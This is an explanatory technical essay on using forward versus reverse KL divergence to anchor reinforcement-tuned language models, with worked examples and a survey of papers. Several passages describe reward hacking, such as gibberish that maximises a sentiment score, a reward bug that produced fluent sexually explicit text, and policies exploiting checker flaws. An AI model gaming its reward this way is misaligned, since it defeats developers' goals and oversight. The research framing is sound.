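# Forward versus reverse KL divergence as anchors for reinforcement-tuned language generators

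## Two ways to keep a reward-trained generator close to human language

A language model assigns a probability to every possible piece of text and generates text by sampling from those probabilities, usually one word or word fragment (a token) at a time. Developers first train the model to predict text written by people. Many then train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes something, a person or another program scores it, and training makes high-scoring text more likely. This makes models more useful but tends to pull their output away from the human language they started with. To limit that drift, developers add a term to training that keeps the model close to its starting point. Most such terms are versions of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Its value depends on which distribution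 comes first, and the two directions are called "forward" and "reverse". Researchers disagree about which direction to use, and some doubt that the choice matters much.

The policy π is the language generator being trained. Given a context x, such as a question or a picture, it assigns each text y a probability π(y|x). The reward r(x, y) is the score for that text. The reference model π_ref is a frozen model, usually a copy of the policy from before reward training. An anchor is any training term that keeps the policy close to human language or to the reference model. The anchor strength β is the weight of that term relative to the reward.

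### What reward does on its own

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, built a game for two programs. A speaker describes a cartoon scene, and a listener sees that scene next to another one and uses the description to pick the right one. Both receive a reward of 1 for a correct pick and −1 for a wrong one. The speaker had already learned to write English captions from human examples. After reward training with no anchor, it described one scene as "it is camping camping [...] camping". The reward depended only on the listener's pick, and the listener was learning alongside the speaker, so any string the two could coordinate on could earn the reward.

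The same experiment tested both remedies. When the researchers added a KL term to keep the speaker close to the original captioning model, it produced a grammatical sentence, "mike is sitting on the tent", though they mark "on" as a mistake. In another version, they kept training the speaker on human captions while it learned from reward. It produced "mike is jenny on the the tent" with a small weight on the captions and "mike is sitting on the ground" with ten times that weight.

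Large chat models fail in related ways when training optimizes a reward too strongly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) lists repeated text, sudden switches of language, excessive special characters and stock openings such as "Certainly!" among the signs. The reward is typically a learned approximation of what people like, and with enough optimization the policy produces text that this approximation overrates.

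### Lost variety and language drift

The camping sentence shows both a loss of variety and a drift away from English, but either can occur without the other. A model could answer every request with the same flawless English sentence, or it could write varied messages in a private code.

Researchers measure variety in several ways. Entropy is the most general:

H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y)

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. A policy that chooses evenly among eight phrasings has an entropy of ln 8, about 2.08 nats, and one that always uses the same phrasing has zero entropy. Because a change of wording can raise entropy as much as a change of substance, some researchers instead draw several answers to one prompt and count how many are distinct, for instance how many solve a problem by a different method. A mode here is a distinct group of likely outputs, such as one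 way of solving a problem or phrasing a message. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) uses "mode collapse" to mean the tendency of policies to concentrate on a single solution.

The third measure, pass@k, comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where an automatic checker scores each answer, usually 1 or 0. It is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If one model solves each problem half the time, and another always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, both score 50% with one attempt. With ten attempts, the first reaches 99.9% and the second stays at 50%. A falling pass@k therefore suggests that a model has stopped producing alternatives, but the evidence is indirect because variety among wrong answers doesn't raise pass@k. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports such a fall in models trained with a reverse KL term or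 with no KL term. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that diversity keeps declining during training without a KL term, and that adding one preserves some diversity but lowers training accuracy.

The other harm is language drift, the movement of a reward-trained generator away from human usage. Structural drift affects form. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, give the example of "is it a cat?" shrinking to "is cat?". Semantic drift affects meaning, as when a program comes to write "an old teaching" for an old man, and it can occur even when the grammar is good. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, illustrate it with a speaker who wants to convey "2 elephants and 1 lion". With no constraint, the message might be "floopy globber". If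 the message only has to be plausible English, it might be "democracy is a political system", which would still work as a code for the animals.

The measures also separate structure from meaning. For structure, Lazaridou and colleagues used the log-probability of a message under a separate model of English that was not given the picture. The unanchored speaker scored −442, against about −9 for the original captioner. For meaning, they used a model that was given the picture, and also counted the words a message shared with human captions of the same scene. Lee and colleagues had their programs translate French to German through English, so they could compare the intermediate English with a human translation.

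Lazaridou and colleagues also describe a pragmatic drift that these measures don't detect. In one round the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", a human-written caption that was true of both pictures. The listener still picked the right picture because the phrase had acquired some extra meaning between the two programs, but a human listener could only have guessed. An anchor that compares the probabilities of texts would hardly detect this drift, since the sentence is ordinary English and fits the scene.

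### The two directions of KL

For two distributions P and Q over texts,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)]

This is an average, over texts drawn from P, of how much more likely P makes each text than Q does. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Putting the reference model or the policy first gives the two directions:

Forward KL: KL(π_ref‖π) = Σ π_ref(y) log [π_ref(y) / π(y)]

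Reverse KL: KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

Forward KL averages over text generated by the reference model, while reverse KL averages over text generated by the policy. The term "forward KL" also applies when a corpus of human text replaces the reference model. Tim Vieira's blog Graduate Descent gives Philip Resnik's mnemonic for the forward direction: "When the truth comes first, you get the whole truth".

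The usual way to penalise reverse KL is to subtract it from the reward. Training then looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

where E stands for the average over prompts and over the policy's own answers. Lambert calls a penalty of this kind the most popular form of regularisation in reinforcement learning from human feedback as of 2026. The alternative is to keep some ordinary training on human text in the mix. Its loss, the likelihood loss, is minus the average log-probability that the policy gives to a fixed set of texts, and it doesn't look like a divergence at all.

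### Why likelihood on human text is a forward KL

Let p be the distribution of the human texts. The likelihood loss is

L(π) = −Σ p(y) log π(y)

Adding and subtracting Σ p(y) log p(y) splits it in two:

L(π) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / π(y)] − Σ p(y) log p(y) = KL(p‖π) + H(p)

The last term is the entropy of the human data. It doesn't contain π, so training can't change it. Lowering the likelihood loss therefore lowers the forward KL from the data to the policy by the same amount. Aboulalaâ (2026) derives this for training on a corpus in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, and Lambert derives it for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

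The identity is exact, but it anchors the generator to the dataset's distribution. Treating this as an anchor to the reference model is an approximation that is sometimes loose.

One problem is that any dataset is finite. Aboulalaâ distinguishes the true distribution of a language, which nobody can observe, from the sample in the corpus. The sample gives zero probability to every sentence it lacks, so a policy that minimised the loss perfectly would only reproduce the corpus. Real networks avoid this because they treat similar contexts similarly and so spread probability to unseen text, but they can still lose rare usages. A phrase that appears in 1% of human texts has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 100 texts, and if it is absent, the loss does not directly penalise the policy for losing it.

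The two methods also pull the policy toward different kinds of text. A likelihood loss on web pages pulls it toward web pages. The reference model fits human writing imperfectly, and according to Lambert it has most often already been instruction-tuned, so a penalty against it pulls the policy toward the prose of an assistant.

The two methods also differ in which prompts they cover. Because a text's probability is a product over its tokens, the forward KL for whole texts is a sum over next-token predictions, with each context weighted by how often it occurs in the data. Contexts that never occur have no weight. If the human data are news articles and the reward comes from maths problems, the loss keeps the policy close to human usage in news articles and affects its maths only through shared network weights. The reverse KL penalty applies to the same prompts and answers as the reward. Developers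 can narrow these last two gaps by sampling texts from the reference model on the reward prompts and using them as the dataset. The likelihood loss then estimates KL(π_ref‖π) itself, apart from the constant and sampling error.

### The price of omission and the price of invention

Suppose the reference model divides its answers evenly between two modes, and reward training leads the policy to drop one and keep the other. Each text in the remaining mode becomes twice as likely as before, so its ratio π/π_ref is 2. Reverse KL averages the log of this ratio over the policy's texts, which gives ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Forward KL averages the log of π_ref/π over the reference model's texts. Half of those now have probability zero under the policy, so the ratio divides by zero and the forward KL is infinite.

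Reverse KL penalizes a collapse of this sort, but only modestly. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on diffusion models, overstates this by describing the collapse as free of penalty because the omitted mode contributes a term of exactly zero. The penalty comes from the remaining mode, whose probabilities have to rise to fill the gap. Dropping texts that make up a share m of the reference model's output adds −ln(1−m) nats, which is 0.01 when m is 1% and only 4.6 when m is 99%. Forward KL would be infinite if a mode disappeared entirely, but language models give every token some positive probability, so the mode only shrinks. If the policy cut its second mode from one half to one in a million, the forward KL would be 6.2 nats, which is large but finite.

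Now suppose a policy adds a phrase that the reference model would produce one time in a million. It gives the phrase 10% of its probability and scales everything else down by a tenth. Nearly all of the reference model's texts become 10% less likely, so the forward KL is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105 nats. The reverse KL is about 1.06 nats, mostly because of the new phrase. The policy writes the phrase one time in ten, 100,000 times as often as the reference model, which contributes 0.1 × ln 100,000 = 1.15 nats. The other texts contribute 0.9 × ln 0.9 = −0.09 nats.

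| Change in the policy | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Drops a mode of mass 0.5 entirely | infinite | 0.69 |
| Shrinks that mode from 0.5 to 0.01 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| Moves 10% of probability to a one-in-a-million phrase | 0.105 | 1.06 |
| Moves 10% of probability to a phrase the reference model never produces | 0.105 | infinite |

So forward KL penalizes invention only weakly, while reverse KL does the same for omission. As a first guess, it is reasonable to expect forward KL to protect variety and reverse KL to prevent drift, but neither is guaranteed. When β is tiny, almost any finite penalty is too small to constrain the policy under either divergence. Semantic drift also often consists of common phrases in the wrong place. "Democracy is a political system" is likely English but a very unlikely description of two elephants and a lion, so an anchor penalizes it only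 if the reference model or the human data is conditioned on the context.

### One bell curve, two peaks

The usual names for these tendencies come from the older statistical problem of approximating a complicated distribution with a simple one. The classic statements are in Christopher Bishop's 2006 textbook and Minka's *Divergence measures and message passing* (2005). Minka approximates a target that has two peaks with a single bell curve, which can't match it everywhere.

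Suppose the target is an equal mix of two bell curves, centred at −3 and +3, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the model is a single bell curve. Minimising forward KL gives the model the same mean and variance as the target, so it is centred at 0 with a standard deviation of about 3.2. It covers both peaks but is highest at the midpoint, where its density is almost thirty times the target's. Minimising reverse KL instead gives a narrow curve on top of one peak that ignores the other. Its reverse KL is roughly ln 2, the same as for the policy that dropped half of its answers. These behaviours are why forward KL is called "mass-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking".

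Minka also gives a discrete example, which is perhaps closer to language. Two variables are either both 0, with probability 1/4, or both 1, with probability 3/4, but the approximation has to choose each variable independently. Forward KL keeps both possible combinations but gives 37.5% of the probability to combinations that can't occur. Reverse KL rules out the impossible combinations but also loses the rarer of the two possible ones. Minka concludes that neither result is inherently better, since it depends on which properties of the target one wants to keep.

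Researchers use the term "zero-forcing" inconsistently. Minka calls the forward direction "inclusive" and the reverse direction "exclusive" or "zero-forcing", because a zero in the target forces a zero in the approximation. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead call forward KL "zero-forcing" in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, although they describe its covering behaviour in the standard way.

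Researchers have applied this picture to language models. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026), for example, uses the mode-seeking tendency of reverse KL to explain why a model trained with it to imitate another should end up with lower entropy than its teacher. In the textbook cases, though, the approximation was too simple to match its target. A large language model can represent many modes at once, and researchers dispute whether the bell-curve intuition still applies.

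### Four positions

The most common practice is to penalise reverse KL, on the view that the greatest danger in reward training is a policy producing text that the reference model would rarely produce. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports that this direction worked better than forward KL in its maths training. Others add a likelihood loss on human text, or a forward KL term, to stop the policy from losing abilities it already had; *The Choice of Divergence* likens the effect to continual rehearsal of an "anchor dataset". A compromise is to use divergences between the two directions, which *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents as a way of trading precision against coverage. Some researchers hold that direction matters little compared with the size of the rewards and the strength of the anchor. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) supports this view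 with a proof that, even under forward KL, the best policy puts nearly all its probability on one strategy once that strategy's lead in reward is large enough relative to the anchor's strength, β.

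## The case for penalising reverse KL

The argument for the reverse KL penalty is that a reward captures only part of what makes text good. It may measure whether readers like a summary or whether a sum is correct, but not grammar, relevance or ordinary word use. A pretrained model has already learned much of what the reward omits. The policy should therefore depart from the pretrained model only where the extra reward justifies it, and the penalty determines how much extra reward a given departure requires.

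### From melodies to language models

In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) tested a reverse KL penalty on music generation. They trained a small network to predict the next note in 30,000 songs, then rewarded it for following rules of melody, such as staying in key. A frozen copy of the original network supplied the probability of each note, and two of their three methods penalised the reverse KL from the new network to this copy. Excessive repetition affected 63% of notes before this training and almost none after it. When they trained a network on the rules alone, the frozen copy gave its notes an average log-probability of −3.65, about the value for a random choice among the 38 possible actions.

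*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to dialogue. Its chatbots learned from a fixed collection of conversations with people, with rewards based on signs such as positive sentiment in the person's replies. Because the chatbots couldn't try out new replies during training, they tended to overestimate the value of text unlike anything in the collection. The penalty kept them near text for which the estimates had some support.

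Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, then applied the penalty to GPT-2, a pretrained language model from OpenAI. They trained a reward model on people's choices between texts and gave the policy a modified reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

The penalty averages to β KL(π‖π_ref) over texts sampled from the policy. It was meant to preserve entropy and to keep the policy within the range where the reward model was valid. In some tasks, people judged only the style of a text, so the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and relevant.

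In a test without the KL penalty, a model rewarded only for positive sentiment continued every sampled prompt with "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!", which the sentiment classifier rated 99.97% positive. Replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus produced different gibberish with about the same score.

A coding error in another model's training showed that the penalty does not prevent fluent but objectionable text. The error rewarded the model for low ratings, while the penalty still favoured natural language. Raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text low ratings, so the model soon wrote only fluent, sexually explicit text, whatever the prompt.

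### A deduction on every token

For a whole text, the penalty is the sum of one deduction per token:

β [log π(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t)]

Here y_t is the current token and y_<t the tokens before it. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers usually add the reward model's score at the end of the text and spread the KL deduction across the tokens. Suppose β is 0.1 and the policy gives a 50% chance to a word that the reference model gives 0.1%. The ratio is 500 and its logarithm is 6.2, so the deduction for writing the word is 0.62. Writing a word that is less likely under the policy than under the reference model raises the reward slightly, but the average deduction over the policy's own texts can't fall below zero.

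### The optimal distribution

Lambert, in *Regularization*, a chapter of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the policy that would maximise this objective if training were perfect. Leaving out the context x, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log (π(y) / π_ref(y))]

Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1. Let Z be their sum over all texts. Dividing by Z turns them into a proper distribution:

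π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

and the objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

Z doesn't depend on the policy, so training can raise J only by lowering KL(π‖π*), which reaches zero when π equals π*. The optimal policy is therefore π*, the reference model with each text's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Training with the penalty thus minimises a reverse KL whose target is π* instead of π_ref.

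Suppose a speaker can describe a picture with three messages, A, B and C, which the reference model sends with probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. A and B are right and earn a reward of 1, while C is wrong and earns 0. If the reverse KL penalty has a weight β of 0.1, the weight of each right message is multiplied by e^10, or about 22,026. After rescaling, the optimal probabilities of A, B and C are about 0.857, 0.143 and 0.00002.

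C almost disappears, but A remains exactly six times as likely as B. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) states the general rule that, for every β above zero, texts with equal rewards keep the odds they had under the reference model. As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the reference model restricted to accepted answers, which here gives A a probability of 6/7 and B 1/7. Without the KL term, any policy that avoids C would be optimal, including one that always sends B. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* points out that the KL term selects one of these many tied policies.

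This is probably the best theoretical argument for the penalty for anyone worried about lost variety. However, it assumes perfect training, and the incentive behind it can be small. In the example, the optimal policy scores J = 0.964. A policy that always sends A scores 0.949, because it gets the full reward and its divergence is only 0.51 nats. Losing B altogether thus lowers the score by 0.015, which noise in training could easily hide. The rule also preserves any imbalance in the reference model, so if B was rare for no good reason, it stays rare.

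### The reference as prior, the reward as evidence

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that the penalty has a more fundamental justification than limiting damage. A policy trained on reward alone should end up producing only the highest-scoring text, and neither better exploration nor a perfect reward would prevent this. They regard this as a flaw in the objective, since a language model is supposed to represent a range of texts.

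In their reading, the reference model is a prior (the beliefs held before seeing the evidence), the factor exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior (the beliefs after seeing it). The three messages show that this can be taken literally. Subtracting 1 from every reward leaves π* unchanged, because the constant cancels in Z. The rewards are then 0, 0 and −1, and exp(r/β) is 1, 1 and 0.000045, which can serve as each message's chance of passing an imaginary test. Bayes' theorem multiplies each prior probability by that chance and rescales, which gives 0.857, 0.143 and 0.00002 again. The optimal policy is therefore the reference model's distribution over messages, given that the message passed. Fitting a trainable distribution to a posterior by minimising reverse KL is a standard statistical method called variational inference.

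For Korbak and colleagues, the practical benefit is that developers can separate the choice of target from the method of reaching it. If a model behaves badly, they can ask whether π* was the wrong goal or whether training missed it. But this separation also weakens the case for reverse KL in particular, because a developer could approach the same target by minimising forward KL instead. Generative distributional control, an earlier method, does this with a similar target, and Korbak and colleagues describe its results as comparable. Korbak (2024) therefore treats reinforcement learning from human feedback as a special case of matching a target distribution in *Aligning language models with human preferences*.

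The Bayesian reading also does not settle how strong the evidence should be. At β = 0.1, a reward difference of 1 multiplies the odds by 22,026. At β = 1, it multiplies them by 2.7, and C would keep a probability of 0.136. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view offers little guidance on such settings.

### Likelihood and entropy

The penalty combines two terms that developers can also use separately:

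−β KL(π‖π_ref) = β Σ π(y) log π_ref(y) + β H(π)

The first rewards the policy for writing text that the reference model finds likely. The second is a bonus for entropy.

Without the entropy bonus, the policy would maximise the average of r(y) + β log π_ref(y). Each message's score is fixed, so the average is highest when the policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring message. The three messages score 0.949, 0.770 and −0.120, so the best policy always sends A. This policy is more predictable than the reference model, even though the anchor rewards resemblance to that model. The entropy bonus prevents this because entropy rises steeply as a message's probability increases from zero.

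*Sequence Tutor* included a version with only the likelihood term. Listeners rated its melodies about as highly as those from one of the two versions with the full penalty. This isn't strong evidence against the entropy bonus, because the researchers generated melodies by sampling from a softmax over the learned scores, which restored some randomness.

The entropy bonus alone fails differently. It would split the probability evenly between A and B, and would do the same for any string the reward happened to accept, which is how Ziegler and colleagues got varied gibberish. With a weight of α on entropy and β on likelihood, the optimum is proportional to π_ref(y)^(β/α) exp(r(y)/α). For the three messages this gives:

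| Terms added to the reward | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood 0.1, no entropy | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Entropy 0.1, no likelihood | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.00002 |
| Both 0.1 (ordinary reverse KL) | 0.857 | 0.143 | 0.00002 |
| Likelihood 0.1, entropy 0.2 | 0.708 | 0.289 | 0.003 |
| Likelihood 0.1, entropy 0.08 | 0.904 | 0.096 | 0.000001 |

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, propose raising the entropy weight. β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1. They show that if 80% of raters prefer one of two answers that are equally likely under the reference model, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. They tested the remedy with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has the same optimum but learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected texts. Asked for short stories about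 a doctor, the ordinary DPO model kept using the same name. Sampling more randomly from that model produced new names but also many non-words. Doubling the entropy weight during training gave similar variety with much less garbling.

They blame the KL penalty for the loss of variety, which seems to me slightly misplaced.

The penalty's entropy term counteracts narrowing, but its weight is too low to prevent it. Raising β would help, though it would also tie the policy more tightly to the reference model's preferences. This is a good reason to weight the entropy term and the reference term separately.

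Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2025), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, make the same split but lower the entropy weight. They argue that people usually sample from finished models with reduced randomness, so training might as well aim for a sharper distribution. With the entropy weight at 95% of the likelihood weight, the score on a programming test rose from 28.8 to 30.7. At 90%, a maths score rose from 26.4 to 28.8, though the reported uncertainty on each figure was about 2 points. Since the two groups moved the weight in opposite directions and both reported gains, the equal weighting in reverse KL looks more like a convenient default than an ideal setting.

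### Advantages in practice

Reverse KL heavily penalises a policy for inventing strings, even ones that no human dataset would contain. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the reference model as a language prior and a "trust region", an area where the policy can safely improve. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) adds a guarantee that if the reference model rarely exploits a flaw in the checker and the KL is small, the policy must rarely exploit it too.

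The guarantee weakens quickly as the KL grows. If the reference model uses an exploit one time in a million, a policy within 0.1 nats of it can use the exploit at most about 1.2% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues allowed 10 nats in their sentiment task, which would raise the limit to about 76%.

The penalty also needs no human text during reward training, because the frozen model scores each sample. This requires running a second model, but a likelihood loss requires a suitable dataset, which may not exist for a new task.

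The third advantage is that when a model is too limited to reproduce everything in its target, reverse KL generally makes it drop some good answers rather than fill the gaps between them with bad ones. The earlier bell-curve example showed this. Omura and colleagues give a two-peaked example that is an exception, in which the reverse KL solution spread across both peaks and the valley between them. Lowering the entropy weight moved the solution onto a single peak.

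### Is closeness to human text a goal in itself?

Critics of the Bayesian reading reply that closeness to web text is a stand-in for goals that belong in the reward. For most requests, they say, a model should always give the answer that looks best. If a user wants ten different ideas, the reward can favour an idea that differs from the previous nine. On this view the penalty is a useful training device because it keeps the policy exploring and slows change enough for the reward model to keep up.

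One argument for the penalty is that the reward may never be good enough to optimise without it. If people can't reliably judge whether a complicated answer is true, a policy that optimises their judgements will learn to exploit the errors, and staying near existing text limits the damage. Another is that some developers want a model that predicts the world well, and the reference model conditioned on some feedback is close to that. Korbak and colleagues add that a full distribution is useful even in translation or summarisation, because it shows the model's uncertainty and the single most likely output is often poor.

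The critics seem right about variety. The penalty gives B one-seventh of the probability because the reference model made A six times as likely as B, but that ratio doesn't measure how often users want B. Protection against a faulty reward is a better argument for the penalty, though its strength depends on how faulty the reward is. An automatic checker for maths answers has fewer flaws to exploit than a learned model of human taste, so the penalty should matter less when training on maths.

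### Current use

Practice has largely followed that division. The penalty remains standard in training on human preferences, although researchers have begun to vary the reference model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares keeping the reference fixed with periodically resetting it to the current policy. In theory, if each round reached its optimum, i rounds with resets would give the same result as keeping the original reference and dividing β by i. The paper also tests that weakening schedule, which improved on a fixed β but didn't match the resets, so the route training takes matters as well as the optimum.

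In RLVR, many recipes have dropped the penalty. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* that GLM-5 was trained without it to speed up improvement, and that Moonshot's Kimi models from K2 to K3 use neither a KL penalty nor a reference model. In TMax, a 2026 recipe for terminal-operating agents that Lambert also worked on, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final recipe set β to zero. Lambert's explanation is that verifiable rewards are much harder to over-optimise than reward models.

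Some RLVR work still uses the penalty. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) gives it a weight of 0.001 when training on school maths problems. In separate experiments that started from untrained models, it penalises reverse KL to the snapshot of the policy that generated the latest batch of samples. Without that term, the widely used algorithm GRPO collapsed when reward came only at the end of a task. Lambert likewise describes attention shifting from drift away from the starting model to drift away from the sampling model, especially for agents that take many turns. Limiting drift from the sampling model can stabilise training, but it doesn't anchor the policy to human language. The snapshot moves along with the policy, so many small permitted steps can still take the policy far from the starting model.

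## The case for adding likelihood on human data

The main argument for adding a likelihood loss on fixed human texts is that a penalty calculated from the policy's own samples has little effect on phrases the policy has stopped producing. The texts stay the same as the policy narrows, so training on them keeps raising the probability of everything they contain, including any phrases the policy has dropped.

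The three messages from the previous section show how much this can matter. The reference model sends A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. A and B earn a reward of 1, C earns 0, and β is 0.1. Suppose noise in training has reduced B's probability to one in a million, and A has taken almost all the rest. In a simple model with one adjustable score per message, the gradient of the objective measures how hard training pushes each score up or down. With a reverse KL penalty, the push on B is proportional to B's current probability and is about 0.0000012. With a forward KL penalty of the same strength, the push is β times the gap between B's probability under the reference model and under the policy, which is about 0.01, or 8,000 times as much. Sampling adds to the problem, because the policy would send B only about once in a million messages, while the reference model sends it once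 in ten.

### Alternating self-play with human examples

Researchers first used the idea in communication games. *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication* (Lowe, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name "supervised self-play" for methods that combine supervised and self-play updates. In one of the paper's games, a speaker describes a picture and a listener has to pick it out of ten. A supervised update raises the probability that the speaker gives a picture its human caption, and trains the listener to find the picture from that caption. In a self-play update, the speaker writes its own message, the listener chooses a picture, and training adjusts both to make the right choice more likely.

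The schedules differ in how they order these updates. The simplest trains on captions until performance on held-out captions stops improving, then switches permanently to self-play. Another alternates between a fixed number of self-play updates and a fixed number of supervised ones. A third chooses the type of each update at random, with weighted probabilities. Some variants also freeze the speaker during self-play, so only the listener changes.

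Lowe and colleagues justify the combination by treating the target language as one that must both agree with the human examples and earn a high reward. A small dataset leaves the meaning of many words open, and self-play can settle some of them. They illustrate this with ten words for ten types of object. Agents that first learned a few of the words from examples then found sensible meanings for others through self-play. Agents that started with self-play invented a complete code of their own, and later supervision corrected only the words it covered, which left different words with the same meaning.

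Self-play filled gaps, but it also undid some of what the agents had learned from people, so one round of supervision at the start was not enough. In the picture game, performance in English usually fell after each round of self-play and recovered after the next supervised round, though the overall trend was upward. The schedule that never returned to the captions did much worse than the others.

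Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, write the method as a single loss:

L = L_task + α L_human

Here L_task is the loss from the game, L_human is the likelihood loss on the pretraining data, and α sets the balance between them. Alternating schedules do roughly the same thing but optimize the two losses in turn, so the ratio of supervised to self-play updates sets the balance instead of α.

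### From PPO-ptx to Kimi K2

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues brought this kind of mixing to large chat models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They called it PPO-ptx, after the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO and the pretraining data they added. The objective is

E[r(x, y) − β log (π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))] + γ E[log π(z)]

The first average is over prompts x and the policy's own answers y. The second, weighted by γ, is over documents z from the pretraining data. Each update takes the gradient from the reward and the KL penalty and adds γ times the ordinary next-word gradient on a batch of pretraining documents. The added term was meant to keep training on human preferences from lowering scores on standard language tests.

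PPO-ptx therefore uses both anchors. The reverse KL penalty applies to the answers to the reward prompts, and the likelihood term applies to pretraining data such as news stories and web pages.

*Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot, describes a more recent version. While training the model on many kinds of task at once, the developers added an "auxiliary PTX loss" on a set of hand-selected, high-quality samples. They wanted to keep the model from forgetting valuable data and from overfitting to the limited set of tasks in reinforcement learning. They report that the loss substantially improved generalisation across domains. The main objective ties the policy only to the earlier policy that generated the latest samples, so only the PTX loss uses a fixed reference.

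This likelihood loss differs somewhat from the anchor in the general argument. Samples chosen for quality cover a much narrower range than human language, and the report doesn't say that people wrote them. Training on them protects the qualities the curators looked for, but may do little to protect unusual but good phrasing that they left out.

It is also unclear whether Moonshot kept the term. The reinforcement learning section of *Kimi K2.5* (2026) doesn't mention it in either the formula or the text. Its absence from the formula alone would prove little, since *Kimi K2* also leaves the PTX loss out of its formula and introduces it separately in the text. *Kimi K3*, a set of July 2026 study notes by Diogenes / Oratis on the next model, lists supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning of separate experts, then a stage in which one model learns from several teachers. The notes don't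 mention a PTX loss, though a summary that short could easily omit one.

Some methods for training reasoning models also blend supervised and reinforcement learning, but mainly to teach better solutions. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* traces many of their reported gains to two software bugs that weakened the supervised baselines. One bug silently dropped part of the training data in each step. This finding undercuts the claim that blending raises scores on the training task, but it is less relevant to whether a likelihood term prevents losses elsewhere.

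### Replaying the reference model's answers

The fixed texts can also come from the reference model. *The Choice of Divergence* does this in its method DPH-RL, which trains models on maths problems and database queries. Before training starts, the reference model answers each problem several times. Problems that it nearly always solves go into a retention set, and the others go into an exploration set. The reference model then writes one more answer to each problem in the retention set. The developers store that answer if it is correct and remove the problem from the set if it is not.

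Training uses only the reward on exploration problems, with no anchor, and only the likelihood loss on the stored answers for retention problems. The reasoning is that the policy needs freedom to change where the reference model fails and has little to gain from changing where the reference model already succeeds. Because the answers are stored, the reference model doesn't have to run during training, which saves computing.

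Because of this split, the reward and the anchor never act on the same problem and compete only through the network's shared weights. The split also leaves each retention problem with a single stored answer, so any variety the method preserves must come from how the network generalises across many problems whose answers differ in style.

### Human text and reference samples

Reference samples are practical because developers can generate as many as they need, for any prompt, in the format they want the policy to use. The expected gradient from these samples is also zero at the start of training, when the policy is still identical to the reference model. Human text starts changing the policy immediately wherever the reference model fits that text imperfectly.

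That early pull is also the reason to prefer human text. Reference samples contain the reference model's mistakes and lack whatever it has already lost, so replaying them preserves its mistakes and gaps. If the reference model made B rare for no good reason, B stays rare, as it does under a reverse KL penalty. Suppose people send A and B 45% of the time each, and C 10%. With a forward KL anchor to their messages and β still at 0.1, the optimal policy would send A and B 49.5% of the time each.

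Human data is becoming harder to separate from model-written data. *Kimi K2.5* describes a fine-tuning set whose candidate responses came from K2, a reasoning version of K2 and several in-house models, with human annotation and several rounds of checking. A likelihood loss on such text would keep a policy close to the language of earlier models, with some corrections by humans.

### What perfect training would produce

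Now suppose that the reward and a forward KL penalty apply to the same prompts. Leaving out the context x, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π_ref(y) log [π_ref(y) / π(y)]

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, derive the policy that maximises it. Adding a little probability to a text y raises J at the rate

r(y) + β π_ref(y) / π(y)

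At the optimum, this rate must be the same for every text that the reference model can produce. If it weren't, moving probability from a text with a low rate to one with a high rate would increase J. Calling the common rate Λ and solving for π gives

π*(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

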